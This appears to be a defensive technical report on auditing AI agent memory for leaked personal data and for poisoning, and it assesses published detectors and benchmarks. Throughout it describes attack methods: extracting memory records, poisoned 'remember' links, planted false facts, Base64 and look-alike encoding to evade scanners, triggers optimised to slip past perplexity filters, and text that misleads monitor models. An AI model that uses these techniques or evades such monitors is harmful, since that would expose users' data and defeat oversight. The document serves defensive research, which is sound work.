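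Structured identifiers are where trained detectors do best. Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, adjusted each detector so that, for any one type of data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured detection rates on the AI4Privacy sentences, using their own labels:

| Type of data | Cisco's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 |
|---|---|---|---|
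| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% |
| US Social Security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | not compared |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same output against the dataset's original labels, their own detector's rate for Social Security numbers dropped from 92.3% to 23.7%. The original labels count many digit strings as Social Security numbers even when nothing in the sentence identifies them as such, and Cisco's detector is designed to ignore those strings. NVIDIA's rate for card numbers rose from 68.5% to 99.7% on another dataset, Nemotron, but NVIDIA had trained its detector on that dataset's training portion. A buyer should ask which text a vendor tested on and what it counted as a correct answer.

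Jha (2026), in *PIIBench*, merged ten public datasets and tested systems on them. Presidio had the highest F1, at only 0.1385, and found nothing for most types of data. Presidio came last in REDACT.

Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says 'your business is none of AI's business'*, reports that Google Cloud DLP, a widely used commercial service, missed 59.5% of the private details in a test of 1,558 documents in 39 languages. The Privacy Filter missed 63.9% and Presidio 68.6%. The founder of Opami, a startup with a competing product, built the benchmark and ran every test himself, and his own product missed 8.3%. Opami has published the test data and raw output so others can check the result, but until they do, the gap between Opami and its rivals deserves little weight. The high miss rates for general-purpose tools are easier to believe because they fit what Vats and colleagues found.

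There is less evidence on secrets in ordinary conversation. *WildCode Revisited* found 34 distinct API keys in 84 conversations, but we can't tell from that count how many keys the detector missed. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns to find candidate secrets in software bug reports, then a trained model to classify each as real or not based on its context. That design would suit memory records, which also mix prose with fragments of code. Even Agent Memory Guard, an OWASP scanner made for agent memory, misses some access tokens.

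None of these detection rates was measured on the memory of a working agent. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy in commercial agents' memory, partly explains why. Public collections of chatbot conversations typically have the personal data removed, and existing benchmarks for agent memory test personalisation rather than privacy, so the researchers had to create synthetic users with card numbers, Social Security numbers and health details.

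*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data under European law, and 7% as containing the kinds that law specially protects, such as health or religion. Health appeared in 61% of the specially protected entries. GPT-4o may have mislabelled some entries, so the true shares could be higher or lower. If its labels are right, about 140 entries held specially protected data, and a scanner that did as badly as Presidio did on highly sensitive data in REDACT would find about ten of them.

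A company can test its scanner by labelling a few hundred of its own memory records, and the same labels may be enough to train a better detector. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, overtook OpenAI's filter on English personal data after training on about 500 examples, and on medical text after about 1,000. Those datasets were synthetic, so real memory records might require more.

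### Other languages and encodings

Detection rates fall sharply in some languages. On card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels counted as genuine, Cisco's detector found 100% in English but 65.3% in Hindi and 65.4% in Telugu. NVIDIA's found 65.5% in English, 41.1% in Hindi and 50.6% in Telugu. Some misses were numbers the detector found but put in the wrong category. For instance, NVIDIA's detector labelled an Indian tax number as a bank routing code. If a company's policy blocks tax numbers but only logs routing codes, the record stays in memory.

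An agent may translate as it summarises, so a Hindi email can become an English record that is easier to scan. The reverse happens when an agent summarises an English email in its user's own language. A team should check which languages its memory store contains before trusting a detection rate measured on English text.

Scanners can also miss sensitive data because of how it is encoded. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, turns a card number into a string that no card pattern matches. Those patterns also miss a card number written out in words. Scanners can decode common formats and convert unusual characters to standard ones before matching, but they can't try every combination. Many encoding problems arise without an attacker. The two GLiNER detectors, for example, often missed IP addresses that appeared inside web addresses. On Nemotron, they found only 72.1%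 and 65.2% of all IP addresses under Cisco's labels.

### Data that is sensitive in combination, or to some readers

Suppose an agent's memory contains one record that an unnamed buyer in the purchasing office has been on sick leave since March, and another that Tom Ellis's orders have gone to a colleague since March. A scanner that checks one record at a time could reasonably pass both, but anyone who reads them together can guess who is ill. In *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Lee, Park and Son address the same problem in conversations by adding up what separate turns reveal about each person. A memory scanner could do this too, but it would first have to work out which records are about the same person.

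Replacing names with placeholders doesn't fully solve this. MemPrivacy substitutes a placeholder for each sensitive item before the text leaves the user's device, and keeps the list of real values there. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), an overview of such methods, asks whether this masking leaves traces that link records. If Tom Ellis is always PERSON_7, a reader can still collect everything about PERSON_7 and may recognise him from his orders. A new placeholder each time would prevent that, but the agent could no longer tell that the records concern one person.

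Other records are sensitive only because of who reads them. The factory closure is routine in the plant director's private memory, but in a store that the whole purchasing office shares, it could reach people whose jobs are at risk. The text is identical in both places, so no method that looks only at text can distinguish them. The software has to compare the permissions on the original plan with those of the user about to receive the record, which it can do only if it saved the record's source.

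Asking a language model whether the current task needs the information is a weaker safeguard. *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) found that models are adequate at finding personal data but much worse at judging which of it a query requires, particularly when a text involves several people. People also find sensitivity hard to judge. In REDACT, annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on the type of data 99.1% of the time, but their agreement on how sensitive an item was had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

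### Embeddings and vector stores

Card patterns can't match embeddings, so a scanner that reads only those will report that a vector store is clean.

An attacker can still recover text from its embedding. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, then correct the guess over several rounds by comparing its embedding with the original. They exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages, which are about as long as a typical memory record. They also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. The attacker needs access to the same embedding model, and longer passages are harder to recover. But a company that deletes a record's text and keeps its embedding may not have deleted the data.

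The scanner therefore has to read the text, either before the software computes the embedding or in the copy stored beside it. Some stores keep only the embedding and a pointer to a document elsewhere, so the scanner has to follow the pointer. If the rule is to block sensitive data, scanning when the data is written is better, because a nightly scan leaves a card number available to the agent for up to a day. Microsoft recommends classifying data when it is written. The built-in strategies in AWS's AgentCore Memory filter personal data from long-term records by default, and AWS advises customers to check periodically that the filter works. A scanner's alert should identify the record without quoting the match, so that card numbers aren't copied into the SIEM.

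### What a missed record can cost

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack that extracts sensitive records from an agent's memory using only the agent's normal input box. The researchers tested it on two agents running on GPT-4o, one that answers clinicians' questions about health records and one that shops online. Each agent had 200 past queries in memory and retrieved the few most similar ones as examples for each new request. The attacker asked the agent to return those examples in the form it normally uses for results, such as text in a search box.

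With 30 such requests, the researchers caused the health agent to retrieve 55 different queries from the 200 it had stored, and it disclosed 50 of them. The shopping agent retrieved 27 of its 200 and disclosed 26. Retrieval was the main limit on the attack, because the agents disclosed nearly every stored query that reached the model's context.

The number of queries the attack extracted depended considerably on how the agent searched its memory. The health agent originally compared queries letter by letter. Having it compare meanings instead, using one common embedding model, reduced the number of extracted queries from 50 to 20. A larger memory exposed more queries but a smaller share of them. With the original search method, the attack extracted 31 of 50 stored queries and 59 of 500.

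MEXTRA depends on different users sharing one memory, and many commercial products now keep each user's memory separate. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted records even when memories were separate, using a malicious tool that the victim's own agent calls. They extracted 80.0% of records when the victim could trigger the tool without limit, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers.

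## Can keyword rules and risk scores recognise a poisoned record?

A false fact has no fixed format, unlike a card number. Rules for detecting poisoning therefore mostly look for the wording an attacker uses to ask an agent to store something, such as the word "remember" or an order to ignore earlier instructions. They work best when the attacker has to make the request openly.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember

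Most major AI assistants can be opened from a web link that fills in a prompt. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026 used such links to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. Microsoft's researchers found over 50 of these prompts from 31 ordinary businesses. Some of the businesses probably used CiteMET, a free package that adds these buttons to a website.

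Microsoft published three queries for finding the links, one each for email, Teams messages and users' clicks. The email and Teams queries work in three steps:

1. Keep links whose domain includes the name of a major assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot.
2. Extract the prompt from the link and decode it into ordinary text.
3. Report the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

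All six of Microsoft's printed example prompts would match the query. One of them contains only a single listed word, "remember", so a synonym would have got it past the query. The query would also flag a harmless link that asks for a summary of an article on the future of packaging. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate. Its word list reflects prompts it had already found, so nobody knows what share of poisoning links the queries catch.

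A match in email shows that somebody received the link, and a match in the click log shows that somebody opened it, but neither shows that the assistant stored anything. Microsoft writes only that these clicks "could have" compromised memories. It adds that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks on Copilot no longer worked. To find out whether a record was stored, a security team has to check the user's saved memories. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, counts a record as stored only if it appears when the testers compare the memory store before and after the session. It doesn't accept a successful memory tool call or the agent's own report as sufficient evidence.

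The queries are still worth running because they take little effort and list users whose memories should be checked. Teams should run them regularly, since Defender's search covers at most 30 days of raw events. The queries don't inspect hidden text in documents and web pages, which Microsoft lists as another route into memory.

### Adding up warning signs

One weak sign may not justify an alert, but several together might. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes a risk score on this principle. Faizan is a researcher at Forcepoint, which sells DLP software, and reports no test of the score. It has four components:

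- 30 points for a phrase that asks for a lasting change, such as "remember this" or "from now on"
- 30 points for a contact, domain or vendor that the organisation hasn't encountered before
- 40 points for a contradiction with an existing memory
- 20 points for a change in a sensitive category, such as payment instructions or vendor information

Faizan also rates the source's reputation, from a company wiki (low risk) to an unknown web page (high risk), but assigns no points to it.

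In Faizan's example, hidden text on a web page tells the agent to remember that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider. The agent extracts a shorter record that names the provider but omits "remember that". By comparison, a user who really has changed travel agency might tell the agent, "From now on, book my trips through Harbour Travel." We assume that in both cases the agent's memory already names a different official provider.

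| Text | Lasting request | Unknown contact | Contradiction | Sensitive category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False provider, on the web page | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| False provider, extracted record | 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Genuine change, user's message | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Genuine change, extracted record | 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |

The attack and the genuine change score the same at each stage. Faizan's design scores records after extraction and before storage, when the phrase that most clearly suggests an attack is often already gone. If memory held no earlier provider, the extracted attack would score only 50. In Faizan's own sample record, the false provider has 70 points and the label "High Risk". That total fits an unknown vendor plus a contradiction, without the 20 points for vendor information. The article doesn't set a cut-off for these points.

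The order in which records arrive can even favour the attacker. If the false Northgate address is the first payment contact in memory, it scores 50 because the contact is unknown and the category is sensitive. Suppose the agent tries to save the genuine address a week later, and the company has corresponded with that address before. The genuine address scores 60 because it contradicts the false one.

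Faizan proposes holding a contradictory memory until the user confirms it. This should work in the travel agency example, since users know whether they have changed agencies. A purchasing clerk may not know which Northgate address is right, and could confirm the false one to finish the invoice. The score is therefore more useful for deciding when to ask someone than for deciding whether a record is poisoned.

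The article's demonstration code uses different rules. It adds 25 points for each of four word patterns that a memory matches and another 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory, and it blocks any memory that reaches 50. An unconfirmed record such as "Tom handles customer support" would reach 50, because "support" is one of the listed words. Faizan calls the code a proof of concept, and it would need a lot of work before anyone ran it in an office.

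### OWASP's memory scanner

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard is free software that screens an agent's memory reads and writes with fixed rules. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes its five detectors:

- Injection markers: phrases that try to override the agent's instructions.
- Sensitive data: patterns for credentials and personal data.
- Protected keys: attempts to change named fields, such as the agent's role.
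- Size: unusually large entries.
- Integrity: hashes that reveal changes to fields that should never change.

A policy file then determines whether the software allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the entry.

The project tested the scanner on 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. The scanner caught 37 of the attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms. Half the scans took under 59 microseconds, which is fast enough to check every write.

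Two of the three misses were access tokens slightly longer than the scanner's patterns allow. One was a GitHub token with 37 characters after its prefix, where the pattern expects 36, and the other was a Google key with 38 instead of 35. Vaishnavi Gudur, the project's creator, chose fixed lengths to avoid flagging random strings, so the patterns go out of date when a vendor lengthens its tokens. The third miss was an entry of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64 KB limit. In normal use, a check for sudden growth should catch such an entry, but each test began with no earlier value to compare it with.

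The scanner caught every injection attack in the test, but this is less impressive because the project chose both the attacks and the rules. The four categories of attack were injection, protected-key tampering, data leakage and oversized entries, none of which covers a plain false statement like the Northgate address.

Fifteen harmless samples are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)^15. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

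*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A scanner that wrongly flags 18% of harmless records would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. The 18% figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. To lower the bound to 1%, the project would need about 300 harmless samples with no false alarms. For a large organisation, the difference between 18% and 1% could be thousands of alerts. The 300 samples would help only if they resembled the records that agents store.

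Version 0.3.0 of OWASP Agent Memory Guard, released in June 2026, has seven detectors, one of which is a trained model. It appears to be the latest release, although OWASP had planned version 0.4.0 for the third quarter. A project update in the GitHub discussion *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* gives a detection rate of 94.2% on the AgentThreatBench benchmark, but no sample size or false-positive rate.

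No outside test of the scanner seems to exist. The UK AI Security Institute's public collection of tests includes AgentThreatBench, but according to Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* documentation, it tests whether agents answer correctly despite poisoned memory, not whether a scanner detects the poisoning. It has only ten memory samples, some of them harmless, so a figure of 94.2% must come from a different set. Gudur's *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* describes a version with "200+" attacks, but its table lists 152. The detection rates in that table work out to about 97% overall, not the 92.5% given beneath it.

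The project's headline claim about real agents comes from Gudur's *I Scanned 1,000 AI Agent Memory Stores. 12% Were Already Poisoned*, which reports a scan of roughly 1,000 memory entries, not 1,000 stores. The scanner flagged 12% of the entries, including 3% for leaked credentials and 2% for data from another session. Only 7% had patterns that suggest injection, and Gudur doesn't report checking whether those were real attacks. A scanner with a 7% false-positive rate would produce the same figure if none of the entries were poisoned.

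Memgar, a similar scanner with 782 patterns and a check for similarity to known attacks, has a larger published test. Its developers report that it detected 94.6% of 74 memory-poisoning attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of 50 harmless samples. On 500 attacks from collections built to test chatbots' safety rules, the detection rate fell to 57.4%, with 8.7% false positives. Some drop is unsurprising because Memgar was built for a different kind of attack, but results will probably change when somebody else supplies the attacks.

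### Few false alarms, few detections

Keyword rules do worse in tests by people who didn't write the rules to fit the attacks. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compared several detectors, including a simple set of regular expressions (text patterns). The regular expressions caught 14.4% of attacks that addressed the model directly and none of the 250 that arrived through content such as a tool's output. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless sentences deliberately filled with suspicious words, and none of 1,500 ordinary texts.

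Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran eight patterns for injection phrases over 750 turns of everyday conversation, and none matched in any of three runs. By the same calculation as before, the upper bound on the false-positive rate for conversations of this kind is about 0.4%. Bhowmik didn't test any attacks, so a scanner that never flags anything would have produced the same result.

A rule can also catch an attack for an unrelated reason. Karunanidhi develops Aegis, a memory system that screens each write with a DLP check for sensitive data, then injection rules, then sometimes a language model. Before the language model ran, Aegis detected 155 of the 250 indirect attacks. All 155 detections came from the DLP check, because the attacks contained strings that looked like credentials, and the injection rules added none. A company that already scans memory for secrets may therefore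 stop some poisoning, but only when the poisoned record contains something that looks like a secret.

Karunanidhi then gave the system 360 false memories with no instructions in them. One said that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. Aegis refused none of them, even with the language model available. They made up 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The attacker in this test knew the questions in advance and worded the false memories to match, which made retrieval more likely but doesn't explain why Aegis failed to detect them. To reject the playlist record from its text, a scanner would need to know the right number.

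### What a matching hash proves

Hashes and signatures address a different attack, in which somebody edits the memory store directly. Memory Guard computes a SHA-256 hash, a widely used fingerprint, for fields that should never change, such as a user's ID. If a later hash differs, the field has changed. This check is very reliable for fixed fields but much less useful for ordinary notes, which agents rewrite all the time.

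An attacker who can edit a record may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. Signing the record prevents this, as long as the attacker can't reach the signing key. The signature also has to cover the record's provenance, or an attacker could change a source label from "web page" to "user" without invalidating the signature. Memgar signs snapshots of the memory store that include each record's content, source and other metadata. A snapshot can also reveal a missing record, even if the record's hash is gone too.

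As with AWS's signed records, a match doesn't show that the text was true when the agent wrote it. Memory Guard and Memgar can both restore an earlier snapshot, but a "known-good" snapshot from 10 March would bring back the false Northgate address.

### Rewording, encoding and look-alike characters

Attackers can avoid a keyword rule by making the same request in different words. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that searches the descriptions of agents' tools for known attack phrases. The scanner caught 116 of 731 malicious sessions, or 16%. It missed the rest partly because of paraphrasing and partly because 52 of the 82 malicious tools behaved badly without any change to their descriptions, so a longer list of phrases wouldn't have caught those.

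Longer lists also catch more harmless text. The filter in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) rejects memories with words such as "skip", "bypass" and "ignore". It would block a record telling the agent to skip a safety check, but it would also block "Skip the Friday call with Northgate". The researchers write that it "catches only the naive attacker" and keep it because it needs almost no resources to run. Keyword rules can also miss translated text. Memgar's patterns cover only English, after its developers removed Turkish, Japanese and Chinese patterns that they hadn't validated.

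Base64 can hide an attacker's phrase from a keyword rule just as it hides a card number. Look-alike characters can also hide the phrase, because a Cyrillic "о", for example, has a different character code from a Latin "o". Spaces or invisible characters inside a word can prevent a match too. Help Net Security notes that such methods can defeat sensitive-data patterns unless the scanner normalises text first.

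Besides decoding common formats, normalising means removing invisible characters and replacing look-alikes with ordinary letters. Unicode's standard conversions handle some variants, such as the wide letters used in East Asian text, but they don't convert Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters, so the scanner also needs a table of look-alikes. It should make these changes on a temporary copy because they would garble genuine Russian text. Normalising recovers listed words that an attacker has disguised, but doesn't help if the attacker used different words. There seem to be no published measurements of how much it improves a memory scanner.

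A model that understands an encoded instruction will probably write the resulting memory in plain language, so a scanner that checks memory writes could read text that an email gateway couldn't. But this rewriting can also remove the phrase "remember that", as it did with the false travel provider.

### Rules about what an agent may store

Some rules work however an attacker words a record. Memory Guard's protected-key rule blocks any write to a named field, so knowing the rule doesn't help an attacker reword the text to get past it. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow write policies, which specify what an agent may store, as the simplest first defence against poisoning. For example, a company could forbid its purchasing agent to save payment contacts and have it look them up in the supplier database instead.

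That policy would have kept the Northgate address out of memory if the agent had stored payment contacts in a separate field. In a free-text note, the software first has to recognise that a sentence gives a payment contact. A keyword list will miss many ways of phrasing that, so developers often use a trained classifier or a language model.

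## Do trained classifiers and language-model judges detect more?

Trained detectors can recognise a request to store something even when it contains no word on a keyword list, and in published tests they catch many more attacks than keyword rules. But every detector in the main test on memory poisoning missed more than half of the attacks that contained no obvious instruction, and the Northgate address is one of that kind.

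### Four kinds of detector

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. A prompt-injection classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples of such attacks and of harmless text. It scores each new text and flags any that score above a threshold.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions on what to flag. It costs more to run than a trained classifier, but a security team can change what it flags in a few minutes by editing the instructions, whereas changing what a classifier flags requires new training data.

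A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of *N* tokens, the filter takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token, based on the tokens before it, and computes:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 75, the perplexity would be 75. Ordinary sentences tend to score low, while the odd strings some attackers generate by computer score high.

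A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers record activations for attacks and for harmless text, then train the probe to tell the two apart. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes are appealing because they reuse computation the model has already done, so developers don't have to pay to run a second model on the text.

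| Detector | Can it run on logged text? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Yes | A small model, which can run locally |
| Language-model judge | Yes | A larger model, local or hosted |
| Perplexity filter | Yes | A model that reports token probabilities |
| Probe | Only by putting the text through a model again | Access to that model's activations |

All of these detectors need the memory's text, which audit logs such as Copilot's leave out. Vendors of hosted models don't normally give customers access to the activations that probes read, so probes mainly suit vendors and companies that run their own models. A company could also run logged text through a separate open model and probe that model.

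### Injection detectors on poisoned text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on text designed to poison memory. PIGuard (86 million parameters) and CommandSans (279 million) use small models. DataFilter uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion as a judge. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning.

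| Defence | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
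| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

PromptArmor did best without any adaptation. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks, so its alerts would be misleading here. Retraining helped PIGuard detect more weak-signal attacks, but it also caused many more false alarms and slightly lowered the detection rate for strong-signal attacks.

Nearly all these percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts, although the full benchmark has about 3,000 of each. If so, PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate would represent three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. Llama 3.1 70B generated the test cases from templates, and PromptArmor ran on the same model, which might have made the attacks easier or harder for it to recognise. A retrained classifier may also have learned the style of the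 templates.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, and they are probably right about plain false facts. A classifier that has never seen either Northgate address will give the false record and the genuine one nearly the same score, much as a DLP rule flags both. More training examples can't fix this, because the correct label depends on who owns the address.

Karunanidhi's tests of the Aegis memory system fit this explanation. The full four-stage screening process detected 83.2% of indirect injection attacks, and it flagged about a tenth as many harmless sentences containing suspicious words as the classifiers in the comparison did. But Aegis refused none of the 360 plain false memories.

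### A scanner for incoming documents

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested an attack and several ways to detect it. They assembled 700 pairs, each matching a realistic document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory for the assistant to store. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a brand the user supposedly prefers. In the other 200, it concerned the assistant's actions, such as always uploading exported files to an outside address.

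One language model drafted a reusable set of attack instructions, and a second explained why each draft failed. The finished instructions worked with many documents and false memories. In each test, the user asked an ordinary question about a document containing the instructions, and the assistant's behavior in a later session showed whether the false memory had affected it.

| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, actions | Used once retrieved, conversation | Used once retrieved, actions |
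|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The storage figures are for assistants that write their own memory. (For DeepSeek's conversation memories, the paper's appendix gives 82.2% instead.) The usage figures are for later tasks on a related subject, for which a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated tasks. Across storage, retrieval and use, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations on the five models with complete figures. For actions, the range was 3% to 66%, with Sonnet 4.6 lowest because it seldom stored those memories.

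The document scanner is a language-model judge that reads a document before the assistant does. It reports whether the document contains injected instructions and, if so, the phrases where they begin and end. Software can then remove the attack and keep the rest. Pulipaka and colleagues counted an attack as located if both reported phrases roughly matched the real ones.

The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9% of attacks in each of three document sets. It located 95.5%, 95.8% and 98.5% of them, so the paper's summary figure of "above 0.96" is true of the average but not of every set. Smaller models did much worse. Gemma-4-E2B detected 67.5% to 85.5% of attacks and located fewer than half.

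No scanner flagged a harmless document. However, the description of the test omits the number of harmless documents and doesn't mention any with innocent instructions, such as "remember to renew your permit". Those are the documents most likely to cause false alarms in an office.

The attacks were also easier than they could have been, because they came from 20 fixed templates. Half were memory updates hidden in places such as web-page comments, and half were classic injection attempts. Pulipaka and colleagues also built an attack that adapts to defences, but they report results for it only against defences that add instructions or warning labels to the assistant's prompt, not against the scanner. On Kimi K2.6, automatically optimised instructions cut the storage of false conversation memories to 6.2%, but the adaptive attack raised it to 64.6%.

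The scanner's results are also weak evidence of how well it would work on memory itself, because it looks for an instruction in the incoming document, and the stored record may no longer contain one (as with the false travel provider). A team that buys such a scanner should use it to check documents before the agent reads them, and shouldn't expect it to clean up a memory store that attackers have already compromised.

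### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Some attacks plant a memory that affects only questions containing a particular phrase, called a trigger. Early versions used strange strings as triggers, which made them easy for a perplexity filter to catch. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, designed an attack to avoid this. (A separate benchmark from July, *MemPoison* (2026), has the same name.)

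The attack uses a trigger that resembles a name, because memory software tends to preserve names when it rewrites text. A natural-sounding sentence links the trigger to the false advice so that the software stores them together. An optimisation program also chooses a trigger that gives the record an unusual embedding, so only questions containing the trigger retrieve it.

Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each candidate memory with GPT-2, an old and small language model, and discarded memories above a limit. They compared their attack with AgentPoison, an earlier one that also uses an optimised trigger:

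| Perplexity limit | MemPoison attack succeeds | AgentPoison succeeds | Correct answers to harmless questions, under MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88% | 39% | 86% |
| 150 | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| 100 | 66% | 0% | 78% |
| 75 | 40% | 0% | 71% |

The strictest limit stopped AgentPoison completely, but the new attack still succeeded 40% of the time. The limit also lowered the agent's accuracy by 15 percentage points, because the filter discarded useful memories too. The loss might be even larger in a purchasing office, since part numbers and unusual company names probably have high perplexity. The Northgate record is a fluent sentence, so it might well pass the filter.

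A related defence uses a language model to paraphrase text, which breaks any wording the attacker depends on. Wang and colleagues paraphrased memories before storage and questions before retrieval, using four models. AgentPoison's success rate fell to zero with all four. The new attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, because paraphrasers also tend to keep names unchanged. Paraphrasing wouldn't help with Northgate either, since a good paraphrase would keep the false address.

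### Probes on a model's activations

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An AUROC doesn't show how many attacks a probe catches at a tolerable number of false alarms, so a security team also needs the detection rate at a chosen threshold.

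Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models using 125 documents. Each document had a harmless version and versions with the attack at the end or at a random position. The best single-layer probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. The attack's position made almost no difference.

The probe for GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.98, even though the attack never caused that model to store the false memory. The probe therefore detects that a document contains an attack, not that the attack worked. An alert from it would justify checking the memory store but wouldn't show that anything in the store is false.

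Probes transfer poorly between models. When the researchers trained a probe on one model and applied it to another, using a simple shared set of coordinates, its AUROC was 0.48 to 0.54, no better than chance. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85. Probes of the same simple type reached 0.77 to 0.88 on the models they were trained for. A company that switches its agent to a new model should expect to retrain the probe or align the two models' activations.

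A probe can be far better than a text classifier on difficult harmless examples. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a probe on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 0.709 for an off-the-shelf classifier. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) argues that probes partly learn features of the surrounding conversation. If so, a probe that scores almost perfectly on one set of conversations may do worse on an office's own conversations.

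### Attacks adapted to the detector

A real attacker can revise an attack that fails, but a fixed test set presents each attack only once. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, imitates this revision by using one model to work out why an attack failed and another to rewrite it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of adaptive attacks. In one, all eight defences against indirect injection failed more than half the time. In the other, attacks succeeded against twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

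According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, these results depend on an attacker who can examine the detector or see where its threshold lies. Someone who alters a supplier's web page usually gets no feedback from the company's scanner. But many detectors are free to download, so the attacker can practise on a copy. A company that uses a public classifier with its default settings is probably less protected than the classifier's published detection rate suggests.

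*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* tested a probe against an attacker with full access to it. The attacker added an optimised string to each attack to lower the probe's score. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, the probe's detection rate fell from 100% to 47.5%. The same string reduced the text classifier's rate only slightly, from 62.5% to 60.0%.

That is a good reason to combine different kinds of detector. Optimised strings like these are also often gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch. An attacker could try to beat several detectors at once, but that should be harder.

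### How a judge can be misled

A language-model judge has to read the attacker's text to assess it. The model receives its instructions and that text as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable boundary between them, so an instruction in the text can influence the judge just as it can influence the agent. *AgentWatcher* (2026) tested its monitor against text that addresses the monitor directly, for example by giving it a false definition of prompt injection.

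*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes a design that makes this harder:

1. A first judge scores a candidate memory from 0 to 1 on each of seven points, including its potential for harm.
2. Ordinary code, which no text can persuade, rejects the memory if its score for harmlessness is below 0.6 or its combined score is below 0.4.
3. A second judge looks for signs that the text misled the first, and the system drops the memory if it finds any.

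The harm assessment includes whether the memory could redirect communications. That criterion is sensible for the Northgate record, and a judge applying it might well reject the record. But the judge would have the same reason to reject Northgate's genuine address.

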